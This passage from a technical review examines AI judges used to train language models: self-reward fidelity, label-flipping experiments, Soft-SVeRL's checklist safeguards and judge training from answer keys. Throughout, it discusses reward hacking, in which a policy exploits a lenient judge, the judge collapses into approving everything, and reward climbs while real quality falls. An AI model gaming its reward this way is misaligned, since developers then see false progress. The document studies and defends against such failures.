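| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Low calibration error alone is weak evidence of a good judge. If half the answers are correct and a judge gives every answer 0.5, its calibration error is zero, although it cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than the perfect score of 0.

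Halving the calibration error also did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, ended at 76.8% with the decision judge and 75.5% with the comparison judge, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points. This makes sense because a policy trained with GRPO learns from how the judge orders the answers within a group and how far apart it places them, and the two judges differed less in these respects than in calibration.

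The calibration did not carry over to harder problems. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed. The decision judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so the judge now overestimated correctness after slightly underestimating it before. It still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89, and the share of wrong answers it approved stayed at 9–10% throughout. This steady rate suggests that the overestimation came from applying the original calibration to harder problems, not from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

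These results are encouraging for a frozen judge, but they come from one random seed, at most 100 training steps, and mathematics only. The policy had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than its judge. The company that built the decision judge also ran the tests.

### Self-reward fidelity

Self-reward fidelity measures agreement with the current model in both roles, as writer and as judge. Zhu and colleagues define it as

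$$\mathrm{SRF}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\,1-|o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for its own answer, and $o(x,y)$ is the score from a trusted evaluator, which the paper calls the oracle. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. With yes/no verdicts, fidelity equals $1-u-v$.

Before the label-flipping experiment began, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the safety prompts as safe and agreed with 84.8% of Llama's verdicts. Flipping 5% of the correct verdicts in the first round lowered that agreement to 80.6%, and flipping 15% lowered it to 72.1%. Training then ran for three rounds of DPO.

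With no flipped labels, answer quality rose to 92.2%. It reached up to 95.6% when the researchers instead corrected some of the model's mistaken verdicts. The results for the runs with flipped labels are below, with first-round changes calculated from the published totals.

| Initial fidelity | Change in round 1 (points) | Change in rounds 2–3, judge keeps changing | Change in rounds 2–3, judge frozen | Final quality, judge keeps changing |
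|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 | 90.2% |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 | 83.8% |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 | 76.6% |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 | 11.6% |

Self-judging training had little net effect when the judge's initial fidelity was about 80.6%, but did serious damage when it was about 72.1%. At 76.3%, answer quality improved in round 1 and then fell by more than seven points, so a developer who checked only answer quality after one round would have seen progress.

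The 17.0% run differs because 83% of its first-round labels were wrong. That round mostly taught the model to prefer unsafe answers, so a large initial loss was inevitable. Fidelity ended at 43.8%. Together with the 11.6% answer quality, this implies that the judge was approving between 50% and 64% of the unsafe answers.

The frozen-judge control separates the harm done by bad labels from the harm done by a judge that has learned from them. In both versions, the policy kept learning from newly written answers.

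The label-flipping stopped after round 1, so the frozen version then learned from the original judge's unflipped verdicts, while the other version learned from the damaged model's labels. The control therefore shows that a changing judge can amplify an early mistake, but not that freezing protects a policy from a judge that stays inaccurate.

#### No universal threshold

The safe level of fidelity depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B began with a fidelity of 71.8% on the same safety prompts, and ordinary self-judging training cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. The model improved consistently only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its mistaken verdicts, which raised its initial fidelity to about 80%. On the ARC reasoning benchmark, Qwen3-4B started at 78.5% fidelity and improved slightly, whereas Llama-3.1-8B would probably have gotten worse on the safety task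 at that level.

High fidelity also does not guarantee improvement. When Zhu and colleagues chose training prompts adversarially, Qwen3-4B's fidelity on general-knowledge questions stayed above 85% in some runs while its answers got slightly worse.

A judge that approved every answer from the original Llama-3.1-8B would have scored 89.9% on fidelity, higher than the model's actual 84.8%. The rise to 91.1% in the run without flips could therefore reflect better judging, more leniency or a larger share of safe answers.

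Comparing fidelity with answer quality gives limited evidence of whether the judge has started approving everything. If the two are equal, either the judge never rejects anything or half of its rejections are mistakes. Llama-3.2-3B ended at 45.4% quality and 44.4% fidelity, which is consistent with a judge that approves nearly every answer, although other combinations of errors could produce the same numbers. Separate approval rates for good and bad answers would show whether this had happened.

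#### The oracle and the number of labels

These experiments use GPT-5's opinion as the truth. It supplied both the quality score and the verdicts used to calculate fidelity, so any mistake it shares with the trained model inflates both figures. In one collapsing run, replacing GPT-5 with Qwen3Guard, a much smaller safety classifier, changed measured quality by at most 1.0 point and fidelity by at most 1.4, so the collapse is unlikely to have been a quirk of GPT-5. This is weaker evidence about subtle errors, since both models could make the same ones.

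Fidelity can be estimated by labelling only a sample of the answers. For a healthy Llama-3.1-8B run with a true fidelity of 91.1%, estimates from 32 labelled answers averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With 256 labels, the standard deviation fell to 1.1 points. Even samples of 32 usually distinguished this run from a damaged one with a fidelity of 74.4%.

The published spread looks too small, however. At this level of agreement, independent random samples of 32 yes/no comparisons would vary by about 5 percentage points, and samples of 256 by about 1.8. Thirty-two labels may be enough to detect a collapse in fidelity, but not to distinguish 80% from 76%, a gap that made a large difference in the label-flipping experiment.

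### Benchmark accuracy and training results

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a public benchmark of answers with known labels. This works well when the judge only has to pick the best of several answers from a fixed model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted performance on that task. For reinforcement learning, it was also important whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Picking among answers does not change the model that writes them, so that model cannot adapt to the judge as a policy can during reinforcement learning.

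The relation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's true improvement is much weaker in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers used another reward model to measure true improvement, so the exact figures are less certain, but they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the results.

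Some researchers argue that accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes affect training more than others. A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer. It also has little effect if it is below the policy's average reward, because the update still lowers the answer's probability. Some errors help the policy improve. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. A policy that started much more likely to give the mediocre answer became stuck on it. When the researchers wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

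A judge's accuracy also depends on the policy being trained. Shang and colleagues propose a version of ranking accuracy that does not count a misranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

The reasons a judge gives may carry information that its verdict lacks. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

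The researchers examined the written justifications and found that RRM-32B reached the right verdict for a wrong reason more often than Qwen3-14B did. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, this applied to 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, RRM-32B would prefer an answer for its bullet points when the answer was better because it was more empathetic. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points without becoming more empathetic.

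Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average performance, while the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Readers should treat the higher correlations with caution, because they rest on only a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to give sound reasons. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided whether each justification matched them.

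A judge's success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used frozen Gemini models to choose the best and worst of four answers to questions about images, then trained smaller models on these pairs with DPO. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on unseen ones. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, the same method raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but lowered it by 1.4 on unseen ones.

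| Policy | Judge | Chosen answer correct | Change on training questions (points) | Change on unseen questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | +3.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | +4.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | +4.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | +5.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | +4.3 | +0.5 |
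| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | −1.2 | −4.9 |

Lin does not test whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results, and six combinations would be too few to show that it does. In this table, the most accurate choices were followed by a loss and the least accurate by a small gain, but with only 200 unseen questions, differences of a point or two could easily be noise. The share of correct choices also depends on how often the policy writes a correct answer for the judge to choose.

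The policies did poorly on unseen MMMU questions mainly because most of what they learned did not transfer. Training on pairs ordered by the answer key rather than by a judge gained 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on unseen ones. The judges' errors turned a small average gain into a loss.

Lin also measured this effect on the weight updates. Gradient fidelity is the cosine of the angle between the update from the judge's labels and the update from correct labels, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 0.76 on MathVista and 0.29 on MMMU. The pairing with the largest loss was Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU. There, the update from correct labels had a cosine of 0.31 with the direction needed for unseen questions, while the update from the judge's labels pointed slightly away from that direction,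 with a cosine of −0.13.

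## Training the judge on labelled examples alongside the policy

Developers can use labelled examples to correct a judge's mistakes as well as to find them. When one model both answers and judges, it can learn in the same update from the scores it gives its own answers and from the labels on examples it judges. Soft-SVeRL, which Cohere published in May 2026, works this way. Its developers combined labelled examples with several other safeguards to prevent the always-yes collapse they had seen in their unprotected run.

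### Earlier methods with one model in both roles

In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one model as both policy and judge on the same human preferences, a method they call SELF-JUDGE. Each record in their data holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. The model learned to write the preferred answer and, as a separate task, to read both answers and reply with a single letter for the better one.

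The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on about 44,000 such comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, then made two copies of the trained model. One copy, the policy, wrote pairs of answers. The other stayed frozen and picked the better answer in each pair, reading the answers in both orders so that their order would not affect its choice. The researchers then used DPO to update the policy on these choices.

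Learning to answer seems to have helped the model judge. A version trained only to judge agreed with held-out human preferences 66.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a version also trained to write the preferred answers. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the writing training raised agreement from 66.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4 preferred the self-trained 7-billion-parameter policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 44.9% of AlpacaEval questions, compared with 35.1% for DPO on the original human comparisons and 33.5% for RLHF with a separate reward model.

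Lee and colleagues also tried using the current policy as the judge instead of the frozen copy. The win rate was 42.4%, 2.5 points lower than with the frozen judge, but the benchmark has only 805 questions, so chance could explain the gap. In both versions, all the human labels came before the self-judging, and nothing corrected the judge after that.

In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each training batch for Qwen2.5-7B mixed reasoning problems with known answers, open-ended instructions, and sets of answers with a known ranking. On the open-ended instructions, the model scored its own answers and learned from the scores. On the ranked sets, its reward was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. Four answers form six pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a reward of 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

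Lu and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn to judge well from its own data alone, because it may exploit weaknesses in its own scoring. When every training batch included labelled rankings, their model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, compared with 83.55 for the separate reward model it replaced. Its AlpacaEval score was 44.84, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with the separate model. These results are encouraging, but RewardBench contains other models' answers, so we can't tell from the higher score whether the judge stayed accurate on the policy's own answers as they changed.

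### Turning an instruction into a checklist score

Soft-SVeRL starts by splitting each instruction into requirements. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" The checklist for this request has five yes/no questions, including whether the response names each book's author. A response that fails only that requirement scores 0.8.

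DeepSeek R1, a far larger model than the one in training, wrote the checklists in advance for about 56,000 prompts. Most have between five and eight items, and they stay fixed throughout training. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. The same model, acting as judge, then answers every checklist question about every answer $J$ times. Let $\hat p_k$ be the share of "yes" votes on item $k$. The item passes if $\hat p_k$ reaches a threshold $\tau_+$, and the soft score $s$ is the share of items that pass. The reward is

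$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=1,\\ \gamma\,s & \text{if } s<1.\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much partial credit is worth. If $\gamma$ is below 1, completing the last item raises the reward more than completing any earlier one. GRPO then computes advantages from the rewards as usual.

Repeated voting takes a lot of computation. With eight answers, six checklist items and eight votes per item, a single prompt needs 384 verdicts. Sharing weights saves the memory a second model would need, but the verdicts still have to be computed.

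### Why a checklist can reduce noise

A single verdict on a whole response is a noisy reward, because one mistaken judgment flips it between 0 and 1. On a five-item checklist, one mistake moves the soft score by only 0.2, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. But the checklist changes the goal, because it gives partial credit to incomplete responses.

Dash and colleagues derived conditions under which the trade is worthwhile. They measured the expected squared error between the policy update from each kind of judge and the update from an exact pass/fail reward. When a response is fully correct, the checklist does at least as well as judging the whole response if the judge approves satisfied items at least as often as it approves correct whole responses.

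Now take a response that fails at least one requirement. The exact reward is 0. A whole-response judge pays 1 with probability $f$, its false-approval rate, so its expected squared error is also $f$. A checklist of $K$ items pays some average amount $m$, with a variance of at most $1/(4K)$ if the judge's errors on different items are independent. The checklist is therefore at least as good whenever

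$$m^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le f,\qquad m=f'+(t'-f')\,\Delta,$$

where $t'$ and $f'$ are the judge's approval rates for satisfied and unsatisfied items, and $\Delta$ is the share of items that the response really satisfies.

Adding checklist items reduces the variance but doesn't change $m$, so it can't correct for a judge that approves most unsatisfied items or remove the bias caused by partial credit.

For GPT-OSS-20B, $f$ was 0.34, $t'$ was 0.87 and $f'$ was 0.28. With five items, the condition holds for responses that satisfy at most two of them but fails for those that satisfy three or four. The book list without authors would score about 0.75 on average, although its exact reward is 0. That bias alone gives a squared error of 0.57.

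By this measure, the checklist does worst on nearly correct responses. The measure overstates the harm, because a nearly correct response often deserves more credit than a badly wrong one, and GRPO subtracts any leniency that applies equally to the whole group. The analysis leaves out this subtraction because it holds the baseline fixed.

In training, checklists helped with the noisier of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B. After 500 steps, the policy trained with this judge scored 84.2% on IFEval with checklists and 80.8% with whole-response verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were 85.0% and 85.6%. Ranking accuracy may undervalue checklist judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, mention a checklist judge that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

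A judge that uses a checklist checks only the requirements listed. Dash and colleagues kept GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and varied the source of the checklists. After 200 training steps, the policy's IFEval score was 75.1% with checklists from the untrained policy, 82.4% with those from DeepSeek R1, and 85.9% with the true constraints stored with the training data. An exact rule-based reward reached 87.2%. Soft-SVeRL uses DeepSeek R1's checklists, so it depends on a stronger outside model even when the policy does all the judging.

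### Gold examples

The gold buffer is a fixed set of examples, each with a prompt, a response, one checklist item and a known label for whether the response satisfies that item. During training, the model judges a gold example several times and earns a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label. These labels are the method's only outside information about whether a response meets a requirement.

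Gold examples address the biases that the judge shares with the policy. Without them, the judge could drift towards accepting whatever the policy tends to write as satisfying a requirement. Dash and colleagues don't report how many gold examples they used or where the labels came from. Developers can generate such labels automatically for tasks with answer keys.

A fixed buffer has the same weakness as a fixed probe set. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Although that comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, it suggests that a judge trained on a weak policy's mistakes may miss those of a better policy.

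When a judge learns from sampled verdicts under GRPO, a gold example also has no effect if every sampled verdict is wrong, because they all earn 0. The paper implies that judge training uses the same group-relative method as the rest of the run. If so, gold examples correct mistakes the judge makes some of the time but do little about those it makes every time. Ordinary supervised training on the labels would avoid this problem, because it raises the probability of the right verdict even when the model never samples it.

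### Replay examples

Replay examples bring judge training closer to the policy's current answers. After scoring a response, the algorithm stores some of the response's items in a replay buffer, with labels taken from the votes. It labels an item satisfied if $\hat p_k\ge\tau_+$ and unsatisfied if $\hat p_k\le\tau_-$, a second, lower threshold, and leaves out items that fall between the two. Dash and colleagues set $\tau_+$ to 0.75 and $\tau_-$ to 0.375, so with eight votes a satisfied item needs at least six "yes" votes and an unsatisfied item can have at most three. The stricter rule for positive labels is meant to keep false approvals out of the buffer.

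The judge produces the labels used for replay. If it approves an unsatisfied item eight times out of eight, the item enters the buffer as satisfied. This weakens the researchers' claim that replay exposes the judge to failures it might otherwise approve.

Replay mostly makes the judge more consistent. If six of eight votes on an item were "yes", the stored label is "yes", and training on it makes "no" votes less likely. Items with unanimous votes change the judge little, because it already agrees with the label nearly every time. Replay therefore strengthens the judge's existing leanings, much as a majority-vote reward strengthens the policy's.

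Replay can still be useful when gold examples have made the judge right more often than wrong on a certain kind of item, because it can carry that improvement over to the policy's latest answers. But if most of the judge's votes on such items are wrong, replay will reinforce the mistake. Chen and Pan's image judge, whose recoveries faded from round to round, shows the risk of relying on self-assigned labels alone.

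### The Yes-rate penalty

Training the judge on labels does not remove the original incentive, because the policy still gets more reward when the judge becomes more lenient. Soft-SVeRL therefore adds a penalty on "yes" votes for some of the policy's own answers. The penalty applies to an item if it got at least one "yes" vote and the response did not pass every item.

The motivation comes from a formula that DPO also uses. For a fixed judge, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

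$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ sums the rest of the expression over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $y$ is an answer known to be good, and the aim is to adjust the judge's weights $\phi$ so that the best policy becomes more likely to write it. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi R(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi R(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

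The first term raises the score of the good answer. The second, which comes from $Z(x)$, lowers the scores of answers the policy typically writes. Raising every answer's score by the same amount brings no benefit, because the two terms cancel.

In Soft-SVeRL, examples with positive labels stand in for the first term and the penalty for the second. Lowering the scores of all the policy's answers would also punish good ones, so Dash and colleagues penalize only answers that failed. They also sample from the current policy, since the ideal $\pi^*$ is not available. They describe the result as a biased approximation. The derivation assumes a KL penalty that the runs did not use, so it explains the shape of the score penalty but does not guarantee that the score penalty works.

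The full objective combines the three parts:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}.$$

$\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for the policy's answers, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ is the reward for matching gold and replay labels, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ is the average rate of "yes" votes on the penalised items. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of each safeguard. The penalty reuses the judge's existing votes, so it needs no extra judging.

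The penalty is limited because the judge's own votes determine whether a response failed. If the judge wrongly accepts the book list without authors, the list's soft score rises from 0.8 to 1.0, so it no longer counts as a failure and escapes the penalty. All five items, including the unmet one, also enter the replay buffer as satisfied.

In a full always-yes collapse, every response passes every item, so the penalty never applies. Only the gold examples would then counteract the collapse, and under GRPO even they have no effect unless the judge occasionally answers "no" correctly. Soft-SVeRL can slow a judge that is becoming more lenient, but it can do little to correct one that already approves everything.

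### One answer, step by step

Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris and says the answer must avoid the word "travel" and end with a question. For one answer, the judge votes eight times on each of these four items. The table uses the thresholds from the experiments, 0.75 and 0.375.

| Item | "Yes" votes | Share | Passes? | Replay label | Penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
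| Exactly three bullet points | 8 | 1.00 | Yes | Satisfied | Yes |
| Every point is about Paris | 6 | 0.75 | Yes | Satisfied | Yes |
| Avoids the word "travel" | 3 | 0.375 | No | Unsatisfied | Yes |
| Ends with a question | 0 | 0.00 | No | Unsatisfied | No |

Two of the four items pass, so $s=0.5$ and the reward is $0.5\gamma$. All four items enter the replay buffer because none falls between the thresholds. The third item would have stayed out if it had received four or five votes in favour.

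If the answer does avoid the word "travel", the third item's replay label is wrong. The buffer doesn't mark this label as less reliable than a gold label.

The penalty applies to the first three items, two of which passed. The paper describes the penalised items as having mixed votes, but the rule in its algorithm requires only one "yes", so the first item also qualifies, although its votes were unanimous.

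The penalty may have little effect on an item even if it is on the list. If the judge outputs "yes" with probability $r$, a small change in the log-odds of "yes" changes $r$ in proportion to $r(1-r)$. Estimated from the vote shares, $r(1-r)$ is 0 for the first item, 0.19 for the second and 0.23 for the third. The penalty therefore acts almost as strongly on the second item, which the judge mostly accepts, as on the third, which it mostly rejects.

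The safeguards conflict on the second item, because its replay label pushes the judge towards "yes" and the penalty pushes it towards "no". With a large penalty weight, the judge may start rejecting requirements that the policy has met, and those responses lose credit they deserve. This would help explain why a heavier penalty gave worse results in the experiments. Dash and colleagues did not test a narrower rule that spared items above the passing threshold. Such a rule would avoid the conflict, but it would also spare false approvals with six or more votes.

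### Results of the protected runs

The researchers trained Command R7B with four versions of the method, for 100 steps each.

| Labelled examples for the judge | Votes per item | Penalty weight | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 73.89% |
| Gold | 3 | 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Gold | 3 | 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Gold and replay | 3 | 0.1 | 76.27% |
| Gold and replay | 8 | 0.1 | 77.02% |

Every version ended above the starting model, and the best gained 3.1 points, whereas the frozen self-judge had produced no gain. The policy improved much more when an outside judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the same kind of checklist, gaining 8.5 points to reach 82.41% at step 200. The self-judging runs had half as many steps, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

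The order of the four results fits the reasoning behind the method, but each change added only 0.7 to 0.8 points, or about four of IFEval's 541 prompts. The researchers report a single score for each version, chosen as the best of several learning rates, which tends to inflate the scores. It would be hard to defend any one of these gains on its own, although the total gain of about 17 prompts is more convincing.

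#### What eight votes can add

The last step in the table raised the number of votes from three to eight. Dash and colleagues attribute the gain to less random variation in the vote shares. More votes give a steadier estimate of how often the judge would output "yes", but they can't correct a judge that usually outputs "yes" when the right answer is "no".

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated votes add. They collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, which judged ten times over whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Votes on the same item were strongly correlated, with correlations $\rho$ of 0.50 to 0.93 on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. In that case, $N$ votes are worth

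$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At the lowest correlation, going from three votes to eight raises this number from 1.50 to 1.78. At the highest, it goes from 1.05 to 1.07. Checklist questions may behave differently from the questions in this study, but if the correlations are similar, the extra votes carried very little new information about the truth.

The number of votes also changes the passing rule. If the threshold was 0.75 in both runs, an item with three votes needed all three, because two out of three is 0.67. With eight votes it needed six. If the votes are independent, an item that the judge approves 80% of the time passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% of the time with eight. An item that the judge approves 30% of the time passes 2.7% of the time with three votes and 1.1% with eight. The second run would therefore have given more credit for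 items that the judge mostly approved and less for those it mostly rejected. The 0.75-point gain could come from that change, from steadier estimates, or from chance.

### Gaps in the evidence

Dash and colleagues demonstrated the collapse over 400 steps but stopped the protected runs at 100, too early to show whether the safeguards prevent collapse or only delay it. A protected run of 400 steps would help distinguish the two.

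The experiments also don't isolate the effect of gold labels. All four runs used labelled examples, as Dash and colleagues note in their summary, and all four used the penalty. We can use the table to get some idea of what replay adds to gold examples, but not to determine how the judge would have fared with gold examples alone.

Another missing control is a run that trains only on the gold examples, without any self-judged reward. Because the judge and policy share weights, learning to recognise when a response meets a constraint could also make the model better at meeting it. Some of the 3.1 points may come from this transfer rather than from the self-judged reward. The training prompts use the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so the gold examples probably covered much of what the benchmark tests.

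For the protected runs, the researchers report the policy's IFEval scores but not how often the judge approved satisfied and unsatisfied items. Rising scores are good evidence that the reward remained useful for those 100 steps, but they don't show whether the judge was getting more accurate, holding steady or slowly becoming more lenient. The researchers could easily have measured this with the exact constraint checks that came with the training data.

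The results also come from one model, the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B, and one kind of task. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false approvals during reinforcement learning, and each of those was also limited to one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this experiment at least adds a different model family.

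IFEval's constraints are unusually easy to turn into separate yes/no questions. A checklist for a short story can cover whether it has a named narrator or stays under 800 words, but much of what makes a story good would be hard to list. Dash and colleagues name open-ended writing, multi-turn dialogue, larger models and longer training as what to test next.

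## Taking judge labels from tasks with known answers

Soft-SVeRL's gold examples stay the same throughout training, so they can't cover mistakes that the policy starts making later. On tasks with an answer key or a test suite, developers can avoid this problem by having a program check every answer the policy writes and also using each result as a label for training the judge. These labels take almost no extra work to produce, and they always describe the policy's current answers.

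### One batch, two rewards

Let $x$ be a problem and $y$ a solution that the policy has just written. A program compares the final answer in $y$ with the key and returns $c(x,y)$, which is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The model then reads $x$ and $y$, without the key, and gives a verdict $z$, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{solve}}(x,y)=c(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{judge}}(x,y,z)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } z=c(x,y),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

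The judge receives the same reward for rejecting a wrong solution as for approving a correct one, so a judge that approves everything is rewarded only when the policy's solution is correct.

The earlier example of 17 × 24 shows how one training step works:

1. The policy writes four solutions, ending in 408, 398, 418 and 48. The program labels 408 correct and the others wrong.
2. These labels are the solving rewards. GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.73 for 408 and −0.58 for each of the others.
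3. The algorithm picks 408 and 398 as judging examples, and the model judges each of them eight times.
4. Suppose the model approves 408 every time and 398 six times. All eight verdicts on 408 earn 1, so their advantages are zero. On 398, the two rejections get +1.73 each and the six approvals −0.58 each.
5. One update applies all these advantages, both to the solutions and to the verdicts.

The model becomes more likely to write 408 and to reject 398. In a self-rewarding loop, the six approvals would have counted in favour of 398.

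The judge must not see the reference answer during training, because it would then mostly learn to compare two answers, which doesn't help on tasks that have no reference answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced a DeepSeek judge that scored 59.8 without a reference answer and 91.6 with one, on a benchmark of answers with known correctness. Taking 32 votes without a reference answer raised the score only to 60.4.

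The labels also include the checker's mistakes. A solution that reaches the right number by a bad argument is labeled correct, as is a buggy program that passes an incomplete test suite, so the judge learns to approve both.

### Unequal numbers of right and wrong answers

If the policy solves only 10% of its problems, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a separate verifier alongside the policy, reports this problem early in training, when most solutions were wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, the verifier quickly collapsed to answering "incorrect" every time.

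Once the policy gets most problems right, the judge may instead collapse into accepting every answer, since that verdict would usually be correct. Training on every sampled answer could therefore encourage the leniency that the labels should prevent.

Let $a$ be the share of correct solutions among the judging examples, and let $t$ and $f$ again be the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong solutions. The judge's average reward is $a\,t+(1-a)(1-f)$. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, this becomes

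$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{t-f}{2}.$$

Balancing the examples therefore makes the judge's reward depend only on $t-f$, the gap that scales the policy's learning signal. A judge that approves everything or rejects everything earns 0.5.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, balance the data by selecting which solutions to use for judging. Each step produces eight solutions to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 labelled solutions. They discard solutions that are malformed, too long or lacking a single final answer. They also drop every problem on which all eight solutions are wrong, reasoning that such problems are beyond the model and teach the judge little. From the remainder they sample 128 solutions, half correct and half wrong, spread over many different problems.

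The last filter may have a drawback, because it keeps the judge from training on groups with no correct solution. When a policy judges itself, a false approval does the most harm in these groups, since no correct solution competes with the wrongly approved one.

*RL Tango* keeps all the examples and changes their weights. It multiplies each advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples with the same label. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. The wrong solutions still outweigh the correct ones in total, but by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

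### Practice at judging and practice at solving

Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one version of each model only for solving problems and another only for judging solutions. They then asked each version whether solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were correct.

| Judging accuracy | Before training | After solving practice | After judging practice |
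|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Practice at judging improved judging at every model size. Practice at solving did nothing for the smallest model's judging and made the middle one's worse, so a self-rewarding model may not become a better judge simply by becoming better at the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not teach a model to judge. But solving practice gave their largest model most of the gain that judging practice did, so the pattern may be specific to small models. Overall accuracy also can't show whether a judge improved by approving more correct solutions or by rejecting more wrong ones.

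Training on judging also improved solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only on judging solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained on solving. The largest judging-only model also needed only about a quarter as many tokens per solution.

Chen and colleagues think these models got better at noticing mistakes in their own work. To support this, they gave models partial solutions with planted errors and found that the models with judging practice recovered more often. Another possible explanation is that the models judge a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the results, so practice at judging is partly practice at solving. That skill would be less useful for judging an essay, where there is no result to compare.

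The researchers also tried several ways to combine the two kinds of practice. The table shows average solving accuracy.

| Schedule | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
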